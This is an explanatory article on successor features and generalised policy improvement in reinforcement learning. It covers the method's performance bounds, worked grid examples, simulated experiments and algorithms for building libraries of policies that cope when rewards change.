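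However, a single overestimate can lead the agent to a worse choice, because it picks the action with the highest predicted value. Suppose the agent's predictions for exiting at A under policy 1 wrongly include 1.1 units of food. It would then exit and earn 1 instead of 1.9, even though its predictions under policy 2 are perfect. Such errors become more likely as the library of policies grows. In their experiments, Barreto and colleagues reduced the problem by continuing to update the successor features of whichever policy supplied the highest value, so that an overestimate would not determine the agent's choices indefinitely.

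If the successor features are exact, an error in the weights w does less harm than the theorem's bound allows. With φmax = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound in the previous section implies that an error of length d in w shifts an action value by at most 10d. Using 10d as ε in the theorem allows the new policy to be up to 200d worse than the best old one. But the agent uses the same wrong weights for every policy, so under those weights the new policy is at least as good as every old one. Switching to the true weights lowers the new policy's value by at most 10d and raises an old policy's value by at most 10d, so the loss is at most 20d.

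The proof also assumes that each action has the same consequences as when the agent learned its predictions, and that the agent alone decides what happens next. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) identifies these as the method's two premises. If several agents share an environment and all switch policies at once, each agent's predictions are based on how its partners used to behave. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for environments that have changed, which reduces to the existing guarantee when they have not.

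### When the new policy is strictly better

The new policy's value in a state is provably at least as high as the highest action value the agent finds there. It therefore beats a stored policy wherever that action value exceeds the stored policy's own value. This can happen because another stored policy does better from that state, or because taking a different first action and then following the same policy would yield more reward.

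Barreto and colleagues give an easily checked condition under which the GPI policy is strictly better than every policy in the library. The condition holds if, for some pair of states, no stored policy has the library's highest value in both. Each stored policy then falls short of the highest value in at least one of the two states, while the new policy at least matches it in both. "Strictly better" means at least as good in every state and better in at least one, which may not be the state where the agent starts.

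The commuter meets this condition, since one policy is best at home and another is best at the café. The coffee-and-food agent does not meet it, because policy 2 has the highest value at the start and ties for the highest at A. GPI still raises the agent's return from 1 to 1.9, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

GPI cannot improve on the stored policies if one of them is already optimal for the new weights, or if one has the highest value everywhere and no change to its first action would help. Similarly, Barreto and colleagues point out that GPI adds little to ordinary training on a single task, because each new policy is at least as good as all earlier ones and the agent can discard the rest. GPI is useful when the agent has learned several policies for different purposes and the rewards then change.

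The value the agent uses to choose an action can be too low even when all the predictions are exact. It is calculated as if the agent will follow one stored policy to the end, but the agent compares the policies again in the next state and may switch. When the commuter leaves home, for example, its chosen route has a value of 2, but the later detour to the second café makes the trip worth more than that.

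### Choosing once or choosing in every state

Earlier researchers also combined policies by comparing their values, but some of their agents compared them only once. The agent in Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues' *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2008) stored the policies it had learned under earlier reward weights and used them to start learning under new weights. According to Barreto and colleagues, Mehta's group was probably the first to both evaluate old policies under new weights and choose among them.

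Mehta and colleagues measured a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. For each stored policy, the agent keeps the average amount of every feature per step. When given new reward weights, it multiplies these averages by the weights and adds them up to score each policy, then improves the highest-scoring one through further learning. Each policy has one score for the whole environment, so the same stored policy scores highest in every state.

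Starting from a stored policy can slow learning on a new task. In an earlier, shorter paper of the same title, Mehta and colleagues tested the method in a simple strategy game in which peasants gather wood and gold and fight off enemies. One of their learners did not divide the game into subtasks. When it had trained on only one earlier set of weights, it learned the new task more slowly if it started from that stored policy. GPI doesn't guarantee faster learning either, because Theorem 1 concerns how well the agent behaves before it learns anything more.

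An agent can also compare whole policies in each state and follow the one with the highest value from there. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) proved in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one. They also describe a case in which two policies earn the same poor return and switching between them is optimal.

This rule considers only actions that some stored policy would take, and its return can depend on how ties are broken. In the coffee-and-food example, both policies have a value of 1 at the start. If the agent follows policy 1, it reaches A, switches to policy 2 and earns 1.9, but if it follows policy 2, it takes the direct path and earns 1. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) shows that tie-breaking can affect returns in general, and that small errors in the values can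 leave the agent with a much lower return than it would get by following the policy that is actually best in each state.

Cheng and colleagues recommend looking one step ahead instead. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best stored policy in the next state. They show that the look-ahead value of an action is never below its GPI value.

| Rule | What the agent compares | Return from the start with weights (1, 1) |
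|---|---|---|
| Best policy at the outset | Each policy's value from the start | 1 |
| Best policy in each state | Each policy's value from the present state | 1 or 1.9, depending on the tie |
| GPI | Each action's value under each policy | 1.9 |
| One-step look-ahead | Each action's reward plus the best policy's value in the next state | 1.9 |

GPI and look-ahead differ when chance affects where an action leads. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Policy 1 earns 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, and policy 2 does the reverse. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 under either policy, so an agent using GPI would prefer a guaranteed 0.6. An agent that looks ahead accounts for being able to choose the better policy once it knows which room it is in, so it values the action at 0.9.

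To compute this, however, the agent must know the probability of each next state, which a successor-feature agent does not store. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) addresses the limitation differently, with a version of GPI that improves on policies whose choices depend on more than the current state.

### Where the idea came from

Barreto and colleagues trace the idea of a controller that runs smaller controllers to at least 1986, in work by Rodney Brooks. They cite the 1997 doctoral theses of Mark Humphrys and Jonas Karlsson for versions that choose between the controllers based on their values. Cheng and colleagues note that control engineers already knew the look-ahead rule as the Multiple Path Construction Algorithm.

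Such methods were not an obvious way to handle new rewards because finding the values took time. Barreto and colleagues ask why an agent should evaluate old policies that may be mediocre at a new task when it could use that time to learn a better one. In a 1999 report, Daniel Bernstein reused old policies in a way that, according to Barreto and colleagues, amounts to their own method with every prediction relearned for each task. In probabilistic policy reuse, a method by Fernando Fernández and colleagues, the agent tries its old policies in the new task, scores them by the rewards they bring, and uses the more successful ones more often. An agent with successor features can skip these trials once it has the weights for the new task.

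*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the GPI theorem does not require successor features. The theorem works with action values from any source, and successor features are a way to get them with little computation.

### How far the new policy can be from the best one

Theorem 1 compares the new policy with the old ones, which may all be bad at the new task. Theorem 2 of Barreto and colleagues compares it with the best possible policy. It assumes that each stored policy πⱼ is optimal for its own weights wⱼ. If w is the new set of weights and Q* gives the optimal action values under w, then

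Q*(s, a) − Qπ(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × distance from w to the nearest wⱼ + ε)

The distance between two sets of weights is the length of their difference, and φmax is again the greatest length of the feature vector on any one step. An agent that has learned an optimal policy for a similar task should therefore do well on the new one.

The proof needs one fact from the previous section. When the weights change from wⱼ to w, no policy's value can change by more than

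b = φmax × distance from w to wⱼ / (1 − γ)

The optimal policy for w is worth at least Q* − b under the old weights wⱼ. Since πⱼ is optimal under wⱼ, it is worth at least as much under those weights. Switching back to w lowers πⱼ's value by at most another b, so πⱼ is within 2b of the optimum under w. By Theorem 1, GPI is at least as good as πⱼ, apart from the penalty of 2ε/(1 − γ). Applying this to the nearest wⱼ gives the theorem. Barreto and colleagues reach the same bound by a slightly longer argument that uses the largest difference in reward on any single step.

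The coffee-and-food example shows how loose the bound can be. The new weights (1, 1) are at distance 1 from both (1, 0) and (0, 1), φmax is 1, and γ is 0.9. With exact values, the bound on the loss is 20, although the best possible return is 1.9 and GPI achieves it. The bound is useful only when the tasks are very close. For weights of (1, 0.01), the nearest stored weights are 0.01 away, so the loss is at most 0.2, and the best possible return is 1.009.

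The distance also depends on the scale of the weights, which doesn't affect what the agent should do. Weights of (2, 0) are at distance 1 from (1, 0), so the theorem again allows a loss of 20, even though the same policy is optimal for both. We can get a better bound by first multiplying each stored wⱼ by the positive number that brings it closest to w, since πⱼ remains optimal for the rescaled weights. In this example, the distance falls to zero.

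Barreto and colleagues suggest using the theorem to build a library with a stored policy near every set of task weights the agent might meet. For tasks with two weights, each between −1 and 1, and with γ = 0.9 and φmax = 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires stored weights within 0.05 of every possible task. A square grid that achieves this has 29 × 29 = 841 policies, and a third weight raises the number to 42,875. The theorem's bound depends only on the nearest policy and leaves out any gain from stitching, so a much smaller library may be enough in practice.

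The bound applies to rewards that are weighted sums of the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) extended it to other rewards. Even when the rewards are exact weighted sums of the features, the agent has no general way to turn its stored predictions into an optimal policy for an arbitrary new task. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as one of the main limitations of successor features.

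## How well has the method performed when rewards were changed?

The theorems bound how much reward a GPI agent can lose on a new task, but the bounds are so loose that the actual loss has to be measured in experiments. All the experiments below were simulations, and most compare the method with agents that cache action values.

### Four rooms and 250 tasks

In the four-room environment from Barreto and colleagues' 2016 paper, the agent starts in one room, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal in the farthest room. Reaching the goal always earns a reward of 1. On the way, the agent picks up any of the twelve objects it passes over. A new task begins every 20,000 steps, when the reward for each of the three classes of object changes to a new random number between −1 and 1, so a class worth collecting in one task may be worth avoiding in the next. A run has 250 tasks, or five million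 steps, and the agent aims to collect as much total reward as possible across them.

The simplest of the three agents used Q-learning, a standard form of temporal-difference learning that always uses the highest value stored for the next state. It started every task with new random values because it did significantly worse when it kept the old ones. The second agent used probabilistic policy reuse. The third used successor features and GPI. It estimated the reward weights from the rewards it received and learned a new policy in each task while using all the earlier ones.

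Over 30 runs, the agent with successor features earned an average return more than twice that of policy reuse, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. Poor tuning is an unlikely reason for the gap, because Barreto and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for policy reuse and nine for successor features, and reported the best of each. Task length matters more, because an agent that starts again every 20,000 steps spends much of its time learning. Longer tasks would probably have narrowed the gap.

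To find out where the advantage came from, Barreto and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPI switched off. The agent then chose its actions using only its newest predictions, which it had copied from the previous task and multiplied by the new weights. It did better than policy reuse at first, but later the two earned reward at the same rate, whereas the agent with GPI stayed ahead. Revaluing a single old policy therefore gives an early advantage, but the lasting gain comes from comparing many policies. In three randomly chosen tasks, the agent learned weights that approximated the reward function well after 200 steps, or 1 per cent of the task.

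### Why learned features worked sooner than exact ones

The agent described so far had exact features for the object classes and the goal, but other versions learned their features from data. During the first 20 tasks, these agents used Q-learning and recorded each step with its reward. Barreto and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the rewards of all 20 tasks from one shared layer, and used that layer's outputs as features. These features only approximated the rewards, but agents using them reached good performance sooner than the agent with exact features.

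Barreto and colleagues suggest that the exact features gave the agent too little to learn from. The exact feature for a class is 1 on the step where the agent touches an object of that class and 0 on every other step. The objects are small, so most steps contain only zeros, and information about an object spreads slowly through the stored predictions. The learned features were active over most of the floor plan, so the agent had something to predict on almost every step. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The network's task was also easy, because its inputs included lists of the objects the agent had collected as of the start and end of each step, and comparing the two lists is enough to identify the object just taken.

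Barreto and colleagues also deliberately made the exact features worse. They added 15 objects in six new classes that never brought reward, which raised the number of features from four to ten, and they added random noise to every feature at every step. Each change reduced the agent's return gradually, and by roughly the same amount with or without the other.

### Reaching for targets outside the training set

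The four-room agent kept learning in every task, so its score combines what it could do immediately with what it learned later. The robot-arm experiment separates the two because the agent never trained on eight of the twelve targets. The arm has two joints, and at each step the agent pushes each joint at full strength in either direction or not at all. The agent trained on four targets in turn, for 200,000 steps each, while Barreto and colleagues regularly tested it on all twelve.

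They compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. The DQN received the current target's coordinates as an input, so it might also be able to handle new targets. They scaled performance so that an untrained network scores 0 and a DQN trained only on that target scores 1.

When the agent with successor features trained on a target, its score there quickly rose to a near-optimal level. Its scores on the other targets rose at the same time, including the eight it never trained on. But its features covered the distance to each of the twelve targets and no others, so training on four also taught it how each movement would change its distance from the other eight.

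GPI also required a change to the reward in the arm experiment. With the negative distance as the reward, every true value is below zero, but an untrained network gives values close to zero. GPI picks the highest value, so it would have favoured the policies the agent knew least about. Barreto and colleagues therefore used 1 minus the distance, which was always positive.

### Collecting objects from a first-person view

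The first two experiments gave the agent its position, or the angles and speeds of its joints. In a follow-up, Barreto and colleagues placed an agent in a 3D room where it saw only an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own viewpoint. The room held five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent collected an object by touching it, and another of the same kind appeared elsewhere. Each episode lasted one minute.

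The agent first trained on base tasks, each of which rewarded one kind of object. It learned to predict their rewards from what it saw and used the predictions as features. If a new task gives each kind of object its own reward, its reward function is a weighted sum of those of the base tasks. Because the features are predicted rewards, a policy's successor features are ordinary action values, one for each base task.

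Having the features stand for base-task rewards solved a problem that Barreto and colleagues had run into when an agent learned its features and successor features together. Each change to the features altered what the successor features had to predict. The altered predictions changed the agent's behaviour and therefore the data from which it was learning the features, which made learning unstable. With base-task rewards as features, the agent can train its successor features on the actual rewards, even if its reward predictions are inaccurate.

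Barreto and colleagues then tested the agent on nine new tasks, some with only positive rewards, some with only negative ones and some with both. The score was the average reward per episode. One version of the agent learned only the weights for the new task, and another also learned a new policy. The researchers compared these with three Q-learning agents that had the same network design. One kept the visual processing it had learned in the base tasks unchanged, one could adjust it, and one started from scratch.

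The version that learned only the weights had to collect some rewards before it could estimate them, but it performed well within a small fraction of the tens of millions of steps in each test. On some tasks the Q-learning agents eventually matched or overtook it. The version that also learned a new policy started equally well, kept improving, and beat the other methods on almost all the tasks.

When all rewards were positive, the new policy added virtually nothing, and the agent kept switching between its old policies. When some rewards were negative, the agent came to rely mostly on the new policy and scored higher than it could with the old ones. The old policies all collected objects, because no base task penalised any. GPI still did well with them on tasks with penalties, sometimes considerably better than the Q-learning agents.

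In another test, Barreto and colleagues chose base tasks in which some kinds of object, such as hats and balloons, always had the same reward as each other. They then tested the agent on tasks where two of these kinds had different rewards, which no set of weights could represent exactly. The agent did worse on some of these tasks, but the effect was generally small.

### Seeking coffee while avoiding food

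A much simpler test, described in a 2020 article by Barreto and colleagues, shows how an agent using GPI can avoid objects when none of its policies has learned to. The agent moves around a 10 by 10 grid containing ten objects, each either coffee or food. When it picks one up, another appears in a random place. The agent learned one policy that seeks coffee and another that seeks food, and was then tested on seeking coffee while avoiding food.

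Suppose coffee lies two squares to the right of the agent and one square up, and food lies directly to its right. The agent can reach the coffee in three steps whether it first steps right or up. With a discount factor of 0.9, and counting only these two objects, the coffee-seeking policy gives the following predictions.

| First step | ψ (coffee, food) | Value when w = (1, 0) | Value when w = (1, −1) |
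|---|---|---|---|
| Right, onto the food | (0.81, 1) | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Up, around the food | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

An agent rewarded only for coffee has no reason to prefer either step. Once food is worth −1, the agent steps up. The coffee-seeking policy ignored food, but its successor features still recorded how much food each action would bring.

Barreto and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times. The GPI agent performed reasonably well from the first step, while Q-learning started with a very low score, improved slowly, and finished above the GPI agent. The researchers also tested other combinations of weights, ranging from avoiding coffee, to seeking both coffee and food, to avoiding food. The GPI agent used the same two policies for every task. Q-learning had to learn each task from scratch and served as the benchmark for how well an agent could eventually do.

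The method that collects more reward in total depends on how long the rewards stay the same. Suppose a GPI agent collects 9 per thousand steps from the start, and a Q-learning agent collects nothing for 50,000 steps and 10 per thousand after that. Their totals are equal after 500,000 steps, so Q-learning collects more only if the rewards stay the same for longer than that. An agent can also combine the two by starting with GPI and continuing to learn, as the better version of the 3D agent did.

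Barreto and colleagues also report that a more complicated body, a simulated four-legged robot, could use GPI to walk in any direction after learning to walk in three.

### When the predictions do not settle

These results depend on accurate successor features, which a neural network may fail to learn. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) address a weakness in the usual learning rule. The rule moves each prediction towards a target that the network also computes, so adjusting the network to bring the prediction closer can move the target away.

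Predictions can grow without limit even in a network with a single adjustable number θ. Suppose the network predicts θ for state A and 2θ for state B, and that the feature in question never occurs, so the correct value of θ is 0. The agent learns only from the step from A to B, which can happen when it learns about one policy from data that another policy collected. With γ = 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ, which is further from zero than the prediction θ. With a step size of 0.1, each update makes θ 8 per cent larger, so after 30 updates it is about ten times its original size and still growing.

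In the arm experiment, Barreto and colleagues computed the targets from an older copy of the network, which they updated every 1,000 steps. This makes learning more stable, but in the example θ would still grow, only more slowly.

The usual rule is a semi-gradient method, which treats the target as fixed when computing each update. Shrirao and colleagues instead use the full gradient, which reduces the squared gap between prediction and target by accounting for how changing the network affects both. In the example, the gap is 1.8θ − θ = 0.8θ, which shrinks as θ approaches zero. With the same step size, each full-gradient update makes θ 6.4 per cent smaller.

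The full gradient can bias predictions when chance affects the next state. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state with a prediction of 0 and a state with a prediction of 1. Ignoring discounting, the right prediction for the action is 0.5, but the squared gap between that prediction and its target is 0.25 every time. The network can shrink this gap by making the two later predictions more alike, even though both were correct. Shrirao and colleagues reduce this bias by averaging the target over several possible next states. With five of them, the unwanted part of the squared gap in this example falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Averaging requires several outcomes of the same action from the same state. For the robot arm, they drew these from the simulator, which an agent in the physical world could not do.

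The method provably converges if it draws a task at random for each update, the network's parameters stay bounded and, in the limit, no two choices are exactly tied. It then approaches points where small changes to the network no longer reduce the objective, though the predictions there may still be inaccurate. The proof does not cover the version that trains on one task after another, which had the highest scores in the experiments.

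| Environment | Tasks | DQN | Successor features, usual rule | Successor features, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, on a grid | 6 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 3.38 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 33.92 | 38.68 | 71.71 |
| U-shaped maze | 8 | 18.98 | 23.82 | 29.54 |
| Medium maze | 8 | 10.87 | 21.00 | 27.10 |
| Large maze | 8 | 15.01 | 19.54 | 27.24 |

The table gives each agent's average return per episode after Shrirao and colleagues trained it on all the tasks in sequence. The full-gradient agent did best in every environment. At the end of training, the squared error in its learning targets was between 5 and 46 times smaller than with the usual rule. Each figure is an average over only three runs.

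The DQN column is a weak comparison because the DQN had a single network and overwrote what it had learned in earlier tasks, while the other agents kept separate predictions for each task. The two successor-feature agents are more informative to compare. In the arm environment, they collected almost the same total reward during training, about 84,000 and 85,000, but afterwards the full-gradient agent scored nearly twice as much across the four targets. This suggests that under the usual rule, the agent's older predictions got worse as it learned later tasks.

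All the final scores come from tasks the agents had trained on, so they measure how well an agent can return to earlier rewards, not whether the full gradient also helps with new ones.

Shrirao and colleagues also replaced one in five of the arm's actions, on average, with a random one. The usual rule then scored 42.3, while the full gradient scored 57.5 with a single next state and 69.3 with five. During training, however, the agent with the usual rule had collected slightly more reward than either of the others.

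The full gradient took no longer to compute than the usual rule. In the U-shaped maze, a training step took 4.3 milliseconds on average with the full gradient, 4.5 with the usual rule and about 1 with the DQN. Both successor-feature agents were slower than the DQN because they had to evaluate every stored policy.

### Help from the researchers

None of the agents in these experiments had to discover that the rewards had changed. The four-room agent received a signal, the arm agent received the new weights, the agent of Shrirao and colleagues began a new set of predictions at each switch, and the 3D agent was tested separately on each new task. Their fast responses therefore don't include the time an agent would need to notice a change by itself.

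The researchers also chose most of the features by hand, knowing which rewards would come later. They did this for the arm, the coffee grid, the full-gradient tests and the main version of the four-room agent. The 3D agent learned its features, but from base tasks that Barreto and colleagues had picked to cover the kinds of object in the later tests.

The four-room, arm, 3D and full-gradient experiments show that successor features can respond to changed rewards much faster than cached values. The experiments did not include a planning agent, so they don't measure how much reward the agents lost by not planning with a model.

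## When does the recomputed policy miss the best behaviour?

New weights change the value of the predicted outcomes, but the predictions still assume that the agent will follow an old policy after its next action. GPI can therefore choose the wrong action when something that no old policy would seek becomes valuable, even if every prediction and weight is exact.

### A reward behind an old choice

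An agent can go left from the start to state L, or right to state R. At L it takes either x or y, and at R it takes z. Each of these three actions ends the episode. The features count x, y and z, so the weights are the rewards for those actions. The discount factor is 0.9.

The agent has learned two policies. The first, learned with weights (1, 0, 0), goes left and takes x. The second, learned with weights (0, 0, 1), goes right and takes z. The second policy never goes to L, but it still has an action for that state. The action happens to be x, an arbitrary choice because neither x nor y was worth anything under its weights.

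Now x is worth 1, y is worth 10 and z is worth 2. The two policies act alike after the first step, so they have the same successor features.

| State and action | ψ (x, y, z) under either policy | Value when w = (1, 10, 2) | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go left | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 9 |
| Start, go right | (0, 0, 0.9) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| L, take x | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| L, take y | (0, 1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
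| R, take z | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

GPI compares 0.9 for going left with 1.8 for going right, so the agent goes right and earns 1.8. Going left and taking y would have earned 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent had started at L, it would have chosen y, because its predictions give y a value of 10 there. But it calculates the value of going left as if it would then take x.

If x rather than y had become worth 10, the agent would have gone left immediately, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. That change is reward revaluation, because the old path to x stays the same. The rise in y is policy revaluation, because the agent also has to make a different choice later. Researchers have tested people on both.

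To value going left correctly, the agent would have to pass the 10 at L back to the start. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) points out that earlier work extended policy evaluation and improvement to lists of policies but did not "back up across policies". Each stored prediction passes information back along only one policy, and neither policy here takes y.

Theorem 2, which limits how far GPI can fall short of the best policy, is little help in this case. The nearest stored weights are (0, 0, 1), at a distance of √(1² + 10² + 1²) ≈ 10.1 from the new ones. With φmax = 1, the theorem allows a loss of

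2/(1 − 0.9) × 10.1 ≈ 202

The actual loss is 9 − 1.8 = 7.2, and no policy can earn more than 9. Rescaling the stored weights made the bound much tighter in an earlier example, but here it only lowers the bound to 201.

Adding a third policy fixes the error. If the agent trains with weights (0, 1, 0), it learns to go left and take y. The successor features for going left under this policy are (0, 0.9, 0), which have a value of 9 under the new weights, so GPI goes left and earns 9. The theorem's upper bound on the loss would still be 185.

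The agent could also correct itself by learning more in the new task. It would take y at L under the new weights, so one update on the step from the start to L, with a step size of 1, would raise the value of going left to 9. But the agent goes right, so it makes this update only if it explores or replays an old step, as was true of the caching agent in the three-state chain.

### Are successor features unsuitable for new tasks?

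Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, drew a strong conclusion from this dependence on the old policy. They compared two agents that had to reach a goal on a 10 by 10 grid, one that learned successor features and reward weights and one that learned action values directly. The agent with successor features adapted much better when the start and the goal moved by one square every 400 episodes.

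It also did better when the goal moved from corner to corner every 100 episodes, averaging 34.5 steps per episode against 99.5 for the other agent. Both agents went back to acting almost at random after each change and then gradually explored less. When the agent with successor features instead took a random action 30 per cent of the time throughout, it learned to reach the first corner but failed at the others, reaching the 200-step limit. It solved the task easily when a goal like the first one came back.

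The features probably contributed to this failure. Lehnert and colleagues used a separate feature for every combination of state and action, so moving the goal put all the reward on steps that the old policy rarely took. From most of the grid, the agent would have predicted almost none of those steps, whichever action it took next. The robot arm in the previous section avoided this problem because its features covered every target.

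Lehnert and colleagues also describe two tasks that differ only in their rewards. The best action at a later state differs between the tasks, so the successor features at an earlier state differ too. An agent that has learned successor features for one task must adjust them for the other. They conclude that successor features are "an unsuitable choice" for transfer, because people usually want to transfer knowledge between tasks with different optimal policies.

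But the agent in their experiments had only one set of predictions, which it overwrote as it learned. With GPI, it would have stored a separate set for each corner, and after one round of the four corners its library would have held a good policy for each. Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy would then have been at least as good as the best of these, apart from errors in the predictions. The evidence therefore counts against reusing one policy's predictions, but is much less relevant to using a library.

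But a library does not remove the dependence on old policies. The agent in the x, y, z example used GPI with two policies and still earned only a fifth of what it could have. *State2vec* (2019) describes the cause as a double dependency. The weights affect a stored value through both the reward and the policy learned for that reward, and new weights replace only the first of these. It adds that GPI will be far from optimal if all earlier tasks are very different from the new one, which can happen but doesn't have to. In the earlier coffee-and-food example, neither old task resembled the new one, but GPI still found the best route because one of the old policies made the right choice at the second step. The library must contain the right later choices, and the distance between old and new weights is only a rough guide to whether it does.

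### Why a finite library can be enough

An agent does not need a separate policy for every possible weight, even though there are infinitely many weights. For example, suppose a commuter has three routes. One provides 1 unit of coffee, another provides 1 unit of food, and a third provides 0.7 units of each. If coffee has weight c and food has weight 1 − c, the routes are worth c, 1 − c and 0.7. The food route is best when c is below 0.3, the coffee route when c is above 0.7, and the mixed route in between, so three policies cover every value of c.

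In general, a policy's value from the start is ψ · w, so plotting it against the weights gives a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two features. The best possible value at each w is given by the highest of these lines. The resulting curve is piecewise-linear because it follows one policy's line until another line becomes higher. It is also convex, meaning it only bends upwards, because each new line has a greater slope than the one it replaces. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for any given weights. The curve therefore has finitely many pieces, and one policy per piece is enough to achieve the best value at every w.

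In research on agents with several objectives, a convex coverage set is a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every choice of weights. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) prove that GPI is optimal for all these weights if the library is a convex coverage set and its predictions are exact. This follows because one stored policy is optimal for the new weights and GPI does at least as well as every stored policy.

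### Choosing which weights to train on next

To build such a library, Alegre and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm, optimistic linear support. The algorithm first trains one policy for each feature, with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the others. It then finds the corner weights, where a different stored policy becomes best. It trains a policy at one of these corners and, if the policy is new, adds it to the library and finds the new corners. It stops when training at the remaining corners brings no improvement.

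The algorithm needs to check only the corner weights because the gap between the best possible value and the best stored value is always largest at a corner. Between two adjacent corners, the best stored value is a straight line and the best possible value is convex, so the gap is also convex and is therefore largest at one of the two corners.

When there are several corners, the algorithm trains first at the one with the most room for improvement. It calculates the highest value possible at each corner given the optimal values it has already found, which is why its name includes "optimistic". For the commuter, this takes five rounds of training.

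| Coffee weight c | Best stored value before training | Highest value still possible | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Not calculated | Coffee route, worth 1 |
| 0 | None | Not calculated | Food route, worth 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Mixed route, worth 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.82 | No improvement |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.82 | No improvement |

With only the first two routes, an agent that cares equally about coffee and food would earn 0.5. The third round raises this to 0.7, and the last two rounds confirm that the library is complete.

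Alegre and colleagues show that the algorithm finishes after a finite number of rounds. They also show that if each policy is within ε of optimal for its own weights, the finished library is within ε of optimal for all weights. If the agent stops early, its loss is at most the largest gap left by the best single stored policy or the bound from Theorem 2, whichever is smaller.

These results cover weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. Alegre and colleagues justify this restriction by noting that the scale of the rewards does not affect which policy is best. But rescaling cannot turn a negative weight into a positive one, so the library may lack a policy for avoiding food. A designer could fix this by adding a copy of each feature with its sign reversed, but that would double the number of features and probably create many more corners.

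In a game where a submarine looks for treasure on a 10 by 11 grid and is penalised for every step, the algorithm trained for three rounds, after which GPI with three stored policies reproduced the behaviour of every policy in the complete coverage set. This is better than the guarantee requires, and it suggests that the agent can often skip learning many of the policies in a coverage set. With a simulated robot arm and neural networks, the algorithm solved the problem after five rounds, while agents that trained on random or worst-case weights had not matched it after fifteen. In another test, the task changed every 10,000 steps, and the algorithm's library of policies always did at least as well as the others without further training.

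### Training for the worst case

An agent can instead train on the weights for which its current library does worst. In *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) consider all weight vectors of length at most 1, including those with negative entries. Their algorithm finds the weights for which the best policy in the library has the lowest value, trains a policy for those weights and adds it to the library. It repeats this until the new policy no longer raises that lowest value.

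In the x, y, z example, this method finds the missing policy in one round. The worst weights for the two stored policies are about (−0.71, 0, −0.71), which penalise both x and z. The best policy for these weights is to go left and take y. With all three policies in the library, the worst weights penalise x, y and z equally, and no policy can avoid the penalty, so the algorithm stops.

Zahavy and colleagues prove their guarantee for an agent that picks one stored policy at the start and follows it to the end. They show that GPI does at least as well as this simpler rule, so the guarantee also holds for GPI. In tests with simulated bodies, the algorithm produced very different ways of moving, although they had not programmed it to seek variety.

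This approach can stop too early because the worst task may be one where every policy does badly. Once the agent has the best policy for such a task, it cannot raise the lowest value any further, so it stops learning even if it could still gain a lot on other tasks. Alegre and colleagues saw this in the submarine game, where the worst-case method learned nothing more after solving the task with the lowest optimal value. In the four-room environment, the method had the best library for the first five rounds and then stopped improving. It may therefore suit an agent that can learn only a few policies, or one whose designers care most about avoiding very bad results.

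### One policy for each feature

Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, asked when an agent needs only as many policies as it has features. They train each policy with a positive weight on one feature and negative weights on all the others, so it learns to collect one kind of object and avoid the rest. They call these policies a set of independent policies, and prove that GPI with this set collects the highest possible total reward on every task.

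The proof assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, that each feature is either absent or present in a fixed amount, and that the agent can collect each feature without collecting the others. The total is also undiscounted, so an agent that collects ten objects in 20 steps scores the same as one that takes 50.

Alver and Precup tested the method on the coffee-and-food grid from the previous section. Their two independent policies did well on all 17 test tasks. The more common library, in which each policy seeks one kind of object and ignores the other, did poorly when one kind was good and the other bad. Adding as many as three more policies to the independent pair made no difference.

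The usual library fails here for the same reason as in the x, y, z example. A policy that seeks coffee and ignores food will walk into any food on its way. With GPI, the agent can avoid food on its next step, but it values later steps as if it would keep walking into food. It may therefore undervalue a route to coffee that it could take safely. A policy that learned to avoid food does not have this problem.

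The agent still did well when it had to work out the weights itself. In one test, the task changed every 500,000 steps and the agent estimated the new weights by regression. The independent policies adapted better than the usual library, and a deep Q-network sometimes failed badly on tasks it had already encountered.

Discounting seems to matter in practice. Alegre and colleagues found that independent policies did poorly on the test tasks in the four-room environment, where later rewards count for less. They suggest this is because the guarantee covers only undiscounted totals. Alver and Precup had set aside optimal discounted behaviour because they took Theorem 2 to imply that it would require a policy for each of infinitely many weights. Such a library would be sufficient, but the piecewise-linear curve shows that a finite environment requires far fewer policies.

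### Deciding whether a new policy is worth learning

The methods so far choose the training tasks in advance. An agent that meets its tasks one at a time has to decide whether to use its library of policies or spend time learning a new one. In *Policy Caches with Successor Features* (Nemecek and Parr, 2021), the agent decides by calculating the most it could gain from a new policy.

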